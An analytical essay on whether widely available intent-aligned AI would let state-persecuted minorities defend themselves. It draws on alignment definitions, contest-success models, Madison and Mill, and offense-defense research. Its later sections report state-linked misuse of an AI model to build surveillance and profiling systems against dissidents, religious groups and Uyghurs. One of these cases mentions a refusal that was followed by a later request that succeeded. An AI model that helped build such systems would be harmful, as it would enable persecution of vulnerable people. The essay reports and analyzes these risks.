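# Whether Widely Available Intent-Aligned AI Would Let Persecuted Minorities Defend Themselves

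## The question and the argument for optimism

Intent-aligned AI tries to do what the person or organization it works for wants. Today's systems do this imperfectly, and much AI alignment research aims to make them do it reliably. Some people expect that once such AI is reliable and nearly everyone can use it, persecuted groups will be able to protect themselves with it. A member of a banned church, for example, would have an assistant working for her that could answer legal questions, write software and translate between languages at any hour.

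The expectation is easiest to believe when the persecutor is a gang or a hostile neighbor. It is much less obvious when the persecutor is a state, which will have AI as well as police, prisons and legal power over the companies that sell AI. This report is about targeted minorities, meaning groups smaller than the rest of the population whose members a state harms or restricts because they belong to the group. A government that jails a journalist for an article is punishing something the journalist did and could stop doing, but a person whom the state restricts for being born into an ethnic group can't escape by changing what she does. Neither can her children or grandparents, most of whom are not activists.

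### Whose wishes the AI serves

The usual definition of intent alignment goes back to *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018) by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He called an AI aligned with its operator when it is trying to do what the operator wants it to do. The definition concerns the AI's motives, not its knowledge or skill. In Christiano's example, an assistant that buys apples because it believes its operator likes them, when the operator prefers oranges, has made a mistake but is still aligned. Christiano treated moral mistakes the same way, and set aside the question of what is right as a separate problem. He called this property "alignment" in 2018, but was calling it "intent alignment" by a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP.

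Christiano himself called the definition "extremely imprecise", and critics have made the same objection. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) points out that an intention may be an explicit instruction, a broader goal, an expected consequence or an outcome that the user would have endorsed. People can therefore describe almost any harm afterwards as "unintended". This vagueness makes little difference for persecution. When an interior ministry asks for the names of everyone who attends an unregistered mosque, the instruction, the goal and the expected consequence all agree, and an AI that supplies the names is intent-aligned on any reading.

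The ministry in this example is the AI's principal, meaning the person or organization whose wishes the AI serves. The term comes from economics, and Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, use it for whoever delegates a task. They count organizations and governments among the entities that pursue goals. In their account of delegation, the principal works out what she wants and conveys it to the AI, which then carries it out. All of these steps can succeed even when the goal is cruel. Korinek and Balwit call this success "direct alignment" and contrast it with "social alignment", which takes in the welfare of everyone the system affects. In one of their examples, a developer learns that the recommendation model he built to keep people engaged on a social network is also increasing political polarization, and he carries on. The polarization is a by-product of his goal, but in persecution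 the principal orders the harm, so closer alignment with the principal produces more of it.

An intent-aligned AI would therefore help a persecutor as readily as a victim. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk* observes that the definition concerns only the relation between the AI and its principal. If a victim and her persecutors used copies of the same model, only the copy she directs would help her. Something like this already happens. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026) recounts Anthropic's finding that state-linked actors used its model Claude for surveillance, including surveillance of dissidents abroad.

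A group of scholars writing for Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, call an AI agent with this kind of unqualified loyalty an "AI henchman". It would break the law whenever that benefited its principal, without the fear of punishment that restrains a human henchman. The scholars want governments to use "law-following" agents instead. That would help minorities against officials who exceed their powers, but it would do little against a government that persecutes them through its laws.

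Value alignment is the stronger property because a value-aligned AI acts on good values, even against the wishes of the person it works for. It would decline to compile the ministry's list. The difficulty is defining "good". In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, Gabriel (2020) distinguishes several things an AI could align with, from literal instructions to values, and describes an AI aligned with values as doing what it morally ought to do, "as defined by the individual or society". Where society approves of the persecution, this definition gives the minority no protection. Korinek and Balwit's social alignment has a similar gap, since in practice it includes the people affected only as far as society considers desirable.

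The training methods also don't favor good values over bad ones. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, call alignment techniques "purpose-agnostic" and argue that whoever sets the values determines whether a system serves safety or oppression. They cite reports that China's internet regulator requires AI companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that their models must decline to answer, about half of them on political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. Developers elsewhere use much the same technique to stop models from explaining how to build a bomb. A model that a persecuting government has trained to its own preferences is therefore intent-aligned with that government, even when officials describe the result as a matter of values.

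### The argument in premises

The case for optimism grants all this. It accepts that the state will have a loyal AI and holds that the targets will have one too. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. Members of a targeted minority will have intent-aligned AI, as everyone else will.
2. That AI will help them hide, document what the state does to them, bring legal cases and organize.
3. This help will offset what the state gains from its own AI.

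Therefore, the argument concludes, the minority will be able to defend itself.

Hopes of this kind are older than AI agents. In *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, Lazar and Cuéllar (2025) recall that the political theorist Langdon Winner was writing about "computer romantics" in 1984. They note that advances in computing have strengthened the communication that democracies rely on, but have also supplied some of the most sophisticated instruments of coercion ever made.

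The fullest recent statement of the argument is Alex Gladstein's *How AI Agents Are Empowering Human-Rights Defenders*, published in the *Journal of Democracy* in July 2026. Gladstein is chief strategy officer of the Human Rights Foundation, a nonprofit that supports dissidents and now trains them to use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks for a user. He concedes that despots will use AI to upgrade their repression. But he argues that tyrants already employ publicists, designers, bankers and investigators, while dissident groups typically have none, so agents that can do this work will strengthen dissidents much more than rulers. Activists will get much stronger, he writes, "maybe even asymmetrically so". By his estimate, projects that took weeks or months now take minutes or hours, and cost ten or a hundred dollars instead of ten or a hundred thousand. He dates the change to January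 2026 and the spread of OpenClaw, open-source software that turns whichever AI model the user picks into a personal agent. He imagines a pro-democracy group in Turkey with twenty employees, whose AI drafts the annual report from meeting transcripts and weekly updates. He thinks the latest open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, are all an activist needs "to level the playing field".

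This is an argument from diminishing returns, and it is a good one for office work. A congregation with no lawyers gains far more from its first than a government with a thousand gains from one more. In an interview for the Human Rights Foundation, Gladstein said that Putin "already has armies, banks, lawyers, design firms", and that AI would soon put almost all of that at the people's disposal. But while an AI can do much of the work of a law firm, it cannot do the work of an army or supply a judge who is willing to rule against the government. The argument also assumes that states already had about as many investigators as they could use, which is doubtful. Gladstein's evidence in the July article is that activists produce things like software and reports faster. He describes no case in which an agent kept somebody out of prison or led a government to relent.

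The case for optimism may be stronger if states gain less from AI than people fear. According to the *Journal of Democracy*'s summary, *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, by L. Jason Anastasopoulos and Jie Lian, argues that AI has inherent weaknesses that dictators cannot escape. The familiar argument that well-meaning people's AIs will outnumber those of attackers fails when the attacker is a state that the majority supports.

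Even if every premise is true, a minority must also gain more from AI than the state does if AI is to let it defend itself where it previously could not. If their gains cancel out, the balance of power is the same as before either side had AI, when states persecuted minorities quite successfully. The argument in Gladstein's article therefore depends heavily on the word "asymmetrically". His November follow-up, *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, makes the more modest point that nobody can fight an AI-powered dictator without AI. That is probably right, and it shows that a dissident should use the tools, but not that she is better off than a dissident was in 2015, when the police had far less AI to use against dissidents.

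### What would count as defense

"Defend themselves" can mean at least three things:

- Some individuals escape harm. They avoid detection, arrest or violence, or they get out of the country.
- The group survives as a community. Its members go on worshipping, teaching their language to their children and recognizing one another as members.
- The persecution stops. The state repeals the law, releases the prisoners and calls off the police.

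These outcomes don't always occur together. Japan's hidden Christians survived as a community for more than two centuries under a ban that the government lifted only in 1873, but many members died for their religion. If an AI got a thousand people safely across a border, it would do a great deal of good but change nothing for the million who stayed.

The outcomes can also conflict. A family that changes its name, stops going to services and speaks the majority's language at home is safer than it was. But if the government's aim was to make the minority assimilate, it has succeeded with that family, and an AI that coached them through the change has helped the government as well as the family. Efforts to end a persecution tend to make the people who join them less safe, because lawsuits need plaintiffs and campaigns need spokespeople, and anyone who comes forward under her own name can no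 longer hide. Later sections assess each form of help, from hiding to organizing, against all three meanings.

### Unequal AI and popular persecution

The premise that targets will have AI too could mean that everyone has some AI or that everyone has equally good AI. At present, only the first is anywhere near true. According to *MIT Technology Review*, as summarized by Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), the top eight models on one widely used leaderboard in October were all closed, meaning they were available only through the developer's website, app or programming interface. Open models trailed by a few months.

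For many jobs, it hardly matters if the government's AI is a few months ahead. Drafting a complaint to a court or translating a witness's statement takes an AI that is good enough for the task, and the document is no worse because the government has a better model. But hiding is a contest. Whether an AI can disguise an anonymous writer's style depends on how good the state's AI is at recognizing it, so a small lead could decide whether the writer is identified.

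The AI that a poor person or someone under surveillance can safely use is often well behind the best open model, let alone the best closed one, as Gladstein acknowledges in his November article. The companies behind closed models can read what users type, and governments can ask for it. Payment usually requires a card from a bank that the company trusts, which by his account shuts out billions of people. A small model on a phone avoids both problems, but he judges such models too weak to run the agents that activists need. Stanley (2025), in *Open vs. Closed*, written for the American Civil Liberties Union, considers it unsettled whether language models will be a centralizing technology like nuclear power or a democratic one like solar. In Stanley's view, this depends partly on how practical it is to run them on local hardware and how many people can train new ones. Even if both sides had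 equally good models, a state would still have an advantage because it can run far more copies at once.

It also matters who wants the persecution. Gladstein describes tyrants opposed by the people, which fits a small ruling group that harms a minority while most citizens dislike or ignore what it does. The minority then has potential allies throughout society, including among the clerks and soldiers who carry out the orders. It has few such allies when a majority supports the persecution. Evidence of abuse may not shame a public that approves of it, and an election may return the same government with a larger mandate. *Accurate Models of AI Risk Are Hyperexistential Exfohazards*, an essay on an AI safety forum, generalizes from such cases. It claims that the preferences of most groups are "not safe to enforce upon the future", and that less than a century ago most countries that thought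 themselves progressive would have erased minorities they now protect. The essay offers little argument for this sweeping claim, but the optimist still needs an answer for the cases that fit it.

Widespread intent alignment makes those cases worse in one respect. Landlords, employers and school principals also have intent-aligned AIs, which will help them find out which of their tenants, staff or pupils belong to the minority if they want to know, even without a government order. Many real populations fall between supporting persecution and opposing it. Some people look away, and others keep quiet because they are afraid. Outsiders can't easily tell fear from approval, since frightened people do not answer pollsters candidly.

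## Why superior numbers do not protect a minority

The best-known case for giving everyone AI assumes that most landlords, employers and other ordinary people will use it well. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made this case in a January 2024 interview with TIME. He said that society, "the good guys", should stay ahead by making faster progress than people who would misuse AI: "And then it's my good AI against your bad AI." The interviewer asked what would happen if someone with an urge to dominate gave an AI that goal. LeCun answered that "smarter, good AIs" would take it down, "the same way we have police or armies."

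According to the outnumbering argument, widespread AI is safe because well-meaning people's AIs will outnumber those of attackers. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published the fullest version of this argument in August 2026 in *The Future is for Everyone*, where he treats a "balance of power" as the basis of safety. He writes that if only one person had a superintelligent AI for cybersecurity, that person could break into almost any system, but if everyone had one, the AIs would repair the weaknesses and every system would be safer than today. Similarly, he writes that one person with a superintelligent lawyer would have an unfair advantage in court, but courts would be fairer if everyone had one. The court example assumes that the court wants to decide the case correctly.

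The argument depends on attackers being few. In *Balance of terror*, a reply on Open Forum to an op-ed by Zuckerberg, David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute describes the idea as a "law-abiding majority" using AI to cancel out a "malicious minority" of criminals, terrorists and hostile states. Wroe doubts that such a balance would be stable with 8.3 billion players, when two were hard enough during the Cold War. In cases of persecution, the majority can also be law-abiding and still be the attacker, since it has a large say in what the law is. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, Fridman told LeCun he believed that "people are fundamentally good" and that AI would empower that goodness. But people who are good in most of their dealings can still want a family from another sect out of their building.

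Zuckerberg relies on more than superior numbers. He writes that the defenders who keep bad actors in check must always have more power and resources, and by defenders he means law enforcement and the military. They will have more computing power than the public and sometimes better models. That is a reasonable plan against bioterrorists, but in a persecution the police and the army are the attackers, and the plan keeps them ahead. In his short section on government tyranny, Zuckerberg promises individuals a private mode that Meta could not read, which would help a targeted minority. He also proposes that AI companies give the government early versions of their models, and engineers, so that it can secure critical systems.

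### Majorities as attackers

James Madison described this problem in *The Federalist 10* (1787), an essay urging New Yorkers to ratify the US Constitution. He defined a faction as a group of citizens, whether a majority or a minority, united by a passion or interest adverse to the rights of others. The other citizens can vote down a minority faction, but popular government lets a majority faction sacrifice other people's rights to its own wishes. The outnumbering argument relies on the same remedy, with AIs in place of votes, so it also fails when the faction is the majority. Madison also saw that a majority can profit from injustice, because any extra tax it puts on the smaller group is money it does not have to pay itself.

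In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill wrote that people once accepted a strong ruler to protect them from lesser oppressors, but that the ruler was just as willing to prey on them. LeCun's comparison of good AIs with police and armies has the same weakness. Advocates of democracy hoped to solve this problem by making rulers answer to the people. Mill replied that the will of the people means in practice the will of "the most numerous or the most active part", which may want to oppress the rest. He thought social pressure could be worse than official pressure because, although its penalties are usually milder, it reaches further into daily life and "leaves fewer means of escape".

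### A simple contest

Being outnumbered would matter less if defending were much easier than attacking, as it is with encryption. A formula from economics gives a rough idea of how much easier it would have to be. Economists use "contest success functions" for struggles in which each side's chances depend on how much both sides put in. Jack Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, applied them to wars, lawsuits, election campaigns and even sibling rivalry. In the usual version, the odds equal the ratio of the two efforts raised to a power, m, which measures how much it pays to be bigger. With m set at 1 and an allowance for the defender's advantage, the formula is:

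chance of successful defense = dM / (dM + S)

M is the minority's effort and S is the state's. The defense advantage, d, is how much more a unit of effort achieves for the defender than for the attacker. Hirshleifer noted that one can read the result as either the probability of winning outright or the share of the prize a side wins. For a minority, that could be the chance that the community survives or the proportion of its members who escape harm.

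Suppose that a minority earns 5% of national income and pays 30% of that in tax, which leaves 3.5%. It spends a fifth of the remainder on defending itself, so M is 0.7% of national income. The state spends 2% of national income on the persecution. These inputs are illustrative. With a d of 1, the minority's chance is 0.7 / (0.7 + 2), or 26%. With a d of 10, it is 7 / (7 + 2), or 78%. A group that earns 1% of national income, with the same tax rate and share spent on defense, does much worse.

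| Minority's share of national income | Its spending on defense | Chance if d = 1 | Chance if d = 10 | d needed for an even chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.7% | 26% | 78% | about 3 |
| 1% | 0.14% | 7% | 41% | about 14 |

Even if the smaller group spent everything it had left after tax on defense, leaving nothing for food or rent, it would only reach the 26% that the larger group reaches by spending a fifth. Both groups also help fund their own persecution. If everyone pays tax at the same rate, the 5% group supplies a twentieth of the state's budget for persecuting it, equal to a seventh of what the group spends on defense.

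Now suppose that AI makes everybody's effort five times as effective. M and S both grow fivefold, so the 5% group's chance is still 26%. Equal AI per person therefore preserves the imbalance, and only a larger d can make up for it. For a 90% chance of success, d would have to be about 26 for the larger group and about 129 for the smaller one. Gladstein's argument depends on an asymmetry of this size if the state is trying hard.

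States often don't try hard, and minorities have survived many half-hearted persecutions. Many countries spend roughly 2% of national income on their armed forces. If the state spent a tenth of that, the 5% group would have its 78% chance even without a defense advantage. But a state that is losing can spend more. With a d of 10, doubling the state's budget to 4% cuts the 5% group's chance from 78% to 64%.

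Other simplifications make the minority's chances look too good. If the advantage of size is more than proportional, as it often is in battle, m is above 1. With m at 2 and d at 1, the larger group's chance falls to 11% and the smaller group's to about half a percent. Persecution also tends to go on for years. If the years are independent, a household with a 78% chance of getting through each year has less than a 30% chance of getting through five.

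### Whether AI favors attack or defense

Nobody has measured d for persecution as a whole. The nearest evidence comes from computer security, where researchers have argued for years about the "offense-defense balance". *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) explains this as how much each side has to invest to win, and traces the term to military studies. The state is usually the attacker, because it wants to get into the phones and accounts of the group's members, but the group is the attacker when it tries to extract evidence from a ministry's files.

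Dave Chismon, a senior official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued in September 2026 that AI will help attackers much more than defenders (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). He used security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political. An attacker wants to know whether a particular weakness can be exploited, and an AI can keep testing until it has an answer, while a defender more often has to wait for permission. *Why AI defence will not cancel out AI attackers* (Heaton, 2026) notes that an AI product cannot free up the budget, and gives everyday examples of what defenders wait for, such as approval to replace an aging server or a time to install updates.

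Some of this applies less to a minority than to a large company. A congregation of forty people has no procurement committee, but it still has to persuade an elderly member to give up a phone that no longer gets updates, and it probably has nobody whose job is security. The attacks Chismon expects were also not yet happening on a large scale in September. Martin notes that software makers had been issuing fixes at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks.

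The largest measured advantage for attackers is in one narrow kind of attack, where someone submits a helpful-looking software fix that hides a new vulnerability. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) cites research estimating that such an attack costs about a thousandth as much as defending against it, and that automated defenses catch around 62% of attempts. For that kind of attack, d is far below 1, but this is little evidence about other attacks. Dissidents should still worry about it, since many of the privacy tools they use are open-source projects that accept fixes from strangers.

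Attackers and defenders look more evenly matched in direct contests. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) set AI agents to break into each other's systems while protecting their own. When defense counted only if it kept services running, there was no statistically significant difference between the defenders' success rate and the attackers'. This is good evidence against the view that attackers always win. The result is less reassuring for a minority, because the agents competed under the same constraints. If evenly matched sides roughly draw, d is near 1, and at that value the side with three times the resources usually wins.

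The October 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* leaves open whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. An attacker needs only one serious software flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all, but most attacks take several steps, and the defender can catch the attacker at any of them. AI is already useful for repairs. In a competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, one system found 77% of the flaws that the organizers had planted in 54 million lines of code and patched 61%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers and defenders can both use tools that find flaws, so the balance between them can shift unpredictably.

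Zuckerberg expects defenders to win in the long run, once AI can make most of the world's code verifiably secure. He may be right, because a program contains a limited number of serious flaws, and developers with good enough AI could remove nearly all of them before release. A targeted minority would then have phones that the police could not hack. That would be a large gain, but the police could still arrest the owners and demand their passwords.

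One could also argue that a minority should hope for weapons that favor offense. The forum post *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?* suggests that governments should monopolize AI that could design cheap and devastating weapons, because nobody could defend against them. A commenter replies that the weak are safe only while they can hurt the strong, and that ordinary people became politically important once a peasant could learn to shoot a knight. But peasants greatly outnumbered knights, whereas a minority is outnumbered. If both sides have guns, the majority has more of them, and armed resistance may give the government an excuse for harsher measures. A weapon that let a few people deter a whole country could offset the majority's numbers, but any small group could then use it, including people who want the minority dead.

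### Passive and divided majorities

The contest formula represents the state by its budget, and an optimist could object that budgets depend on people. Most members of a majority do not persecute anyone, and some may privately hate what the government is doing.

The economist Timur Kuran explained how such people can matter. In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989) he modeled a citizen who decides which side to support in public by weighing the rewards and punishments attached to each side against the discomfort of hiding what he thinks. The citizen ignores which outcome would be better for the country, because his influence on it is negligible. He keeps quiet as long as the opposition looks weak. Each person who comes out against the government makes it a little safer for the next, so a minor event can set off a rush. Kuran's main example was Iran, where a CIA study found the Shah's position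 very secure in September 1977, 16 months before the monarchy fell. His later article *Now out of Never* gave a similar explanation of the events in Eastern Europe in 1989.

Public support for a persecution could be insincere in the same way, and might then collapse quickly. But a minority can't plan around this because, as Kuran argued, nobody sees such a collapse coming. He reports that even Khomeini privately doubted that the Shah would fall. Until support collapses, people who silently disapprove keep paying the taxes that fund the police.

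The same mechanism can also work against a minority. In *Ethnic norms and their transformation through reputational cascades*, Kuran describes how people adopt ethnic customs and loyalties to protect their standing with their own group, which puts pressure on others to do more. He regards ethnic hatred as a by-product of this process rather than its main cause. An employer with no feelings about a minority may stop hiring its members because other employers have stopped and customers are starting to notice that this one has not. Passive people may therefore become allies or persecutors, and it is hard to predict which.

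Indifference may help a minority more than secret sympathy. Mill thought that religious freedom existed in practice almost only where people no longer cared enough about religion to quarrel over it. Where the majority's feeling was still "genuine and intense", he wrote, the majority had given up little of its claim to be obeyed. An AI can't do much to make people indifferent, and a government that wants to persecute a minority will use its own AI to keep them from losing interest.

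Majorities also split, and Madison hoped this would do the most to protect minorities. He argued that a large republic contains so many interests and sects that a majority will seldom share a motive for oppressing anyone. If it does, its members will have trouble discovering how many they are and acting together. He added that people who know their purpose is unjust distrust one another, which makes them harder to organize. This was a good argument about factions formed around debt or trade. But voters who disagree about taxes, religion and war can still despise the same people, so the argument did much less for those whom most voters had agreed to exclude, such as the nearly 700,000 slaves counted in the first US census in 1790.

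AI could weaken the practical obstacles to majority organizing that Madison relied on. AI agents can help members of a hostile majority scattered across a continent find one another, draft bills and run campaigns. The targeted minority gains the same abilities but has fewer members to organize.

In *The Federalist 51* (1788), Madison considered one other safeguard, a "will in the community independent of the majority", such as a hereditary monarch. He thought it precarious because such a power might side with the majority against the minority, or turn against both. A value-aligned AI that refused a majority's orders would be such a will, so his objection would apply to it too.

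### Outside help and hiding

Foreigners and exiles can add to the minority's effort. With a d of 1, the 5% group would need outside help worth another 1.3% of national income each year to have an even chance. In a country with a national income of $500 billion, that is $6.5 billion a year, far more than most persecuted groups could raise. A trading partner that makes persecution expensive, or a faction inside the majority that blocks the budget, can spend far less and still help by lowering the state's effort, S. Protest movements also tend to do better when large numbers join, so a small group needs allies for protest too.

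Hiding is the best reply to the argument from numbers, because a person who hides successfully does not have to outspend anyone. Hirshleifer himself thought that the ratio formula suits open battlefields where both sides know everything. Where there are refuges and information is imperfect, he preferred a formula based on the difference between the efforts:

chance of successful defense = 1 / (1 + e^(k(S − M)))

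Here k measures how much a given gap in effort matters. A side that makes no effort loses everything under the ratio formula but keeps something under the difference formula, because finding and seizing all the spoils takes effort even when nobody resists. With k = 1 and effort measured as a percentage of national income, a minority that spent nothing against a state spending 2% would have a 12% chance of winning, and one that spent 0.7% would have a 21% chance.

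This formula suits people in hiding better, but it makes equal AI for both sides look worse for the minority. If AI doubles what both sides can achieve, the ratio between them stays the same, but the gap doubles from 1.3 to 2.6 and the minority's chance drops from 21% to 7%. The exact figures depend on k, which is arbitrary here, but the minority's chance would fall regardless, as long as the state is making the larger effort and AI improves the state's searching as much as the minority's hiding.

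## What the same AI gives the state: cheaper analysis, more data, more computing power

In the examples so far, AI gave both sides the same boost, but one side may gain much more than the other. The 5% group, for example, has a 26% chance of defending itself when d is 1. If AI makes the group five times as effective and the state only twice as effective, that chance rises to 47%. If the boosts are reversed, it falls to 12%. Gladstein expects dissidents to gain more, because they start with so few skilled people. The state is more likely to gain more when the job is searching through records, since it holds most of them.

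### Records the state can compel

Staying out of government records is much harder than staying off social media. States issue identity cards and register births, homes and vehicles. Most require identification to buy a SIM card, and they license the phone companies, which can tell who called whom and roughly where each phone was. Police can order a bank or a hospital to hand over its files, or take someone's phone at a checkpoint and copy everything on it. Elected governments have many of these powers too. *The ‘Authoritarian Use of Technology’* (2026), a survey by the British campaign group Privacy International, takes examples from Britain and the US as well as from Egypt and Saudi Arabia.

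Some registers record who belongs to the group. Rwanda's identity cards recorded whether the holder was Hutu or Tutsi, and killers checked them at roadblocks during the 1994 genocide. A government with a register like that doesn't need AI to find most of the group. It may want AI to help find the people the register misses, such as converts, children of mixed marriages and families who registered as something else.

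AI finds such people by combining files. A phone company's call log lists numbers and times, and the SIM register links those numbers to names. Location records show which phones are in the same building every Friday at noon, and the population register shows who lives with their owners. Ordinary software could combine these files long before modern AI if they shared an ID number. Language models can also match a misspelled name in a hospital letter to a nickname in a text message, and can write up the result for an officer with no training in data analysis.

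AI is more useful to whoever holds more data. An AI helping a member of the minority may analyze data as well as the state's AI does, but it has much less to work with. It can read what is on her phone, what her friends send her and what is public, but not the police duty roster or the list of informants in her congregation.

A case in Mali shows how few people are now needed to combine a country's records. *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes a single Claude subscriber, probably an independent consultant in Bamako, who built a surveillance platform called Lakana 360 for the state intelligence service. The platform covers all three of the country's mobile operators, about 25 million SIM cards, and collects call records, text messages and voice calls. The subscriber designed it to recognize a speaker who changes SIM cards, infer when people are meeting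 in secret, flag users of encryption and VPNs, and match people against the national biometric register. An officer can enter any phone number and get a dossier written by a language model. Malian law requires a court order for some of these records, but the dossier tool doesn't require one.

Anthropic banned the consultant's account, but the ban did not affect the platform, which runs local models on local machines. Claude had helped write the software and had not analyzed the dossiers, so Anthropic could see what the consultant was building but not whom the agency used it against. The company notes that Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists, opposition figures and members of civil society.

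Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units that it links, with high confidence, to paramilitary and domestic security agencies. The units shared no code or staff, but both were building tools for a central case-management system called Arman. A file in Arman lists a person's national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts, and has a tab marked "action". One unit, which had provincial offices and seven departments, used Claude to build a web interface for Arman and to analyze 155,216 tweets, from which it named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The other, based in Qom, used Claude to build a tool that identifies people from their phone numbers. It also used Claude to build a browser extension, disguised as a guide to prayer times, that collected identities from social networks in bulk.

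The larger organization claimed to have profiled 6,388 Iranians in one year, though a security office has reason to exaggerate its output. Anthropic does not report what happened to the people profiled. A separate Iranian operator used Claude to design parts of a system that would combine license-plate recognition with intercepted phone identifiers, so that police could connect a car with the phones inside it.

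Opponents of the Iranian government also used Claude for surveillance. Anthropic traced one operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. Its operators scraped more than 500 social media channels and sorted people inside Iran by city, age, occupation, political views and arrest history. They also had Claude impersonate a real activist in conversations with his contacts. Their work was fairly similar to what the security units did with tweets using the same model. But the exiles had to rely on public posts and deception, while the units could log what they found in a state system that already contained national ID numbers and criminal records.

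### Facial recognition and unrest in China

The best measurements of how AI and data work together come from an older technology, facial recognition. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) studied Chinese police purchases of these systems. A 2018 contract with police in Heilongjiang province called for a system covering at least 30 million people. The paper combined records of nearly three million government purchases with news reports of 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation, its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter.

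Testing whether the AI then prevented unrest was harder. Police buy more of it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if AI caused protests. The study therefore used the weather, which the police can't control. On days when people are protesting elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder affect whether a protest also happens in a given place. If AI works, weather that favors protests should lead to less unrest where the police already have more AI.

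One additional standard deviation of police AI reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. AI that hospitals, schools and other public bodies had bought made no clear difference, which suggests that the reduction came from policing rather than from a generally more modern local government.

Cameras alone did not measurably reduce unrest. But where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, a one-standard-deviation increase in the combination cut the effect of weather on unrest by about half. Footage was apparently of little use without software to search it, and the software was more effective with more footage.

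The estimate for AI alone is imprecise and is significant at the 5% level in only two of the four versions of the analysis. The police also chose where to buy AI, so some unmeasured difference between prefectures may explain part of the result. The main analysis leaves out purchases by provincial governments, which account for almost 40% of police AI contracts in Xinjiang, the home region of the Uyghurs. The study is therefore better evidence about unrest in general than about the persecution of a minority. The study does not attribute China's stability mainly to AI.

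Repression also helped Chinese firms improve their products. Firms that won a police contract after a period of unrest released about ten more software products in the next two years, including some for commercial customers, and became roughly three times as likely to start exporting. A government with less data and fewer engineers can then buy software built on what these firms learned from helping to police China's population.

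### Analysis that once needed trained staff

*AI-tocracy* found that police departments hired fewer people in the year after buying AI, and that more of the new recruits had desk jobs. Labor has always been one of the main costs of surveillance. East Germany's secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time employees in 1989, or one for every 180 citizens, and people had to read or listen to whatever it collected. Facial recognition reduced the need for officers on patrol, and language models can now do much of the reading and writing.

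The clearest example in Anthropic's report is a Chinese office that gathers intelligence on religious groups. Anthropic writes that the work once took many teams of analysts and that a single office now produces thousands of investigations a month with an AI assistant. One operator ran four streams of work at once, using Claude to read material in several languages and fill in official templates. The targets included Catholic cardinals across Asia, leaders of the Presbyterian Church in Taiwan, the Tibetan administration in exile, and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans. Not all the targets were prominent; one was an instructor at a college affiliated with Falun Gong.

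The operator collected birth dates, immigration dates, social media handles and the floor plans of religious buildings. Each dossier also had to identify a *zhuashou*, a "grab handle" that officials could use as leverage over the target. Anthropic believes the accounts belonged to an operation aligned with the Chinese government, partly because one user disclosed that they were an information security officer for the state. Anthropic doesn't say how confident it is in this attribution, and it gives no staffing figures that would show how much labor the AI saved.

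Chinese local police and state security offices used Claude for "stability maintenance", the party's term for suppressing unrest and dissent. Anthropic found three linked operations:

- A municipal cyber police unit had Claude query a government surveillance database and write daily reports on politically sensitive incidents.
- A police academy student got Claude to produce guidance that named ten private citizens for "control", which can mean intercepting petitioners, coercive questioning or close monitoring. Claude had refused an earlier request.
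- A local state security bureau produced daily briefings on dissidents abroad. It asked for the gathering point, route and end of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver, and for details of venues in Turkey that hosted Uyghur cultural events. It then turned its methods into a manual for using AI.

Anthropic also does not rate its confidence in these attributions or report whether the police acted on the ten names. The manual may be the most informative detail, because an office writes a manual when it expects more of its staff to do the same work.

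In another Chinese operation, Claude scored foreign news articles for political sensitivity and turned them into government briefings. It processed only about 15 to 30 articles a day, which one person could read in a morning. Anthropic has medium confidence that a contractor with government clients ran the operation.

The operation against Uyghurs in Syria was the most advanced. Its operator worked in Chinese, knew no Arabic, and wanted information about ethnic Uyghurs who had recently joined the new Syrian army. The operator used other tools to copy messages from over 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. Claude turned them into structured Chinese records of who was short of money, separated from family or losing faith in the cause. The operator also singled out people who still had relatives in Xinjiang. Using those relatives as leverage requires the help of security agencies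 inside China.

The operator then approached people in Syria who might have access to the Uyghur units and offered to pay them for reports. Over several days, Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and checked the deception for mistakes in the role of an Arabic-speaking expert. Anthropic suspects that the resulting paperwork was for a case officer. It has only low confidence that the operator was a contractor for Chinese state security and not an agency acting directly, and it does not say that anyone agreed to inform. The operator may also never have carried out its plan to flood platforms with complaints about journalists at the *Uyghur Post*.

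This case matters particularly to minorities because many speak languages that few police officers know. An agency could record every call in a village and still learn little until it found a translator it trusted. AI translation weakens that protection. It also helps members of the minority read official notices or talk to foreign lawyers, but most of them already had to learn the majority's language.

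In Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying*, Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, says that AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient but is not fundamentally changing whom governments target. He is probably right about which groups they target, but perhaps less so about which members of those groups. Famous exiles were always worth a team of analysts, while ordinary churchgoers were safer because nobody would spend a week investigating each one. That week of work may now take a few minutes.

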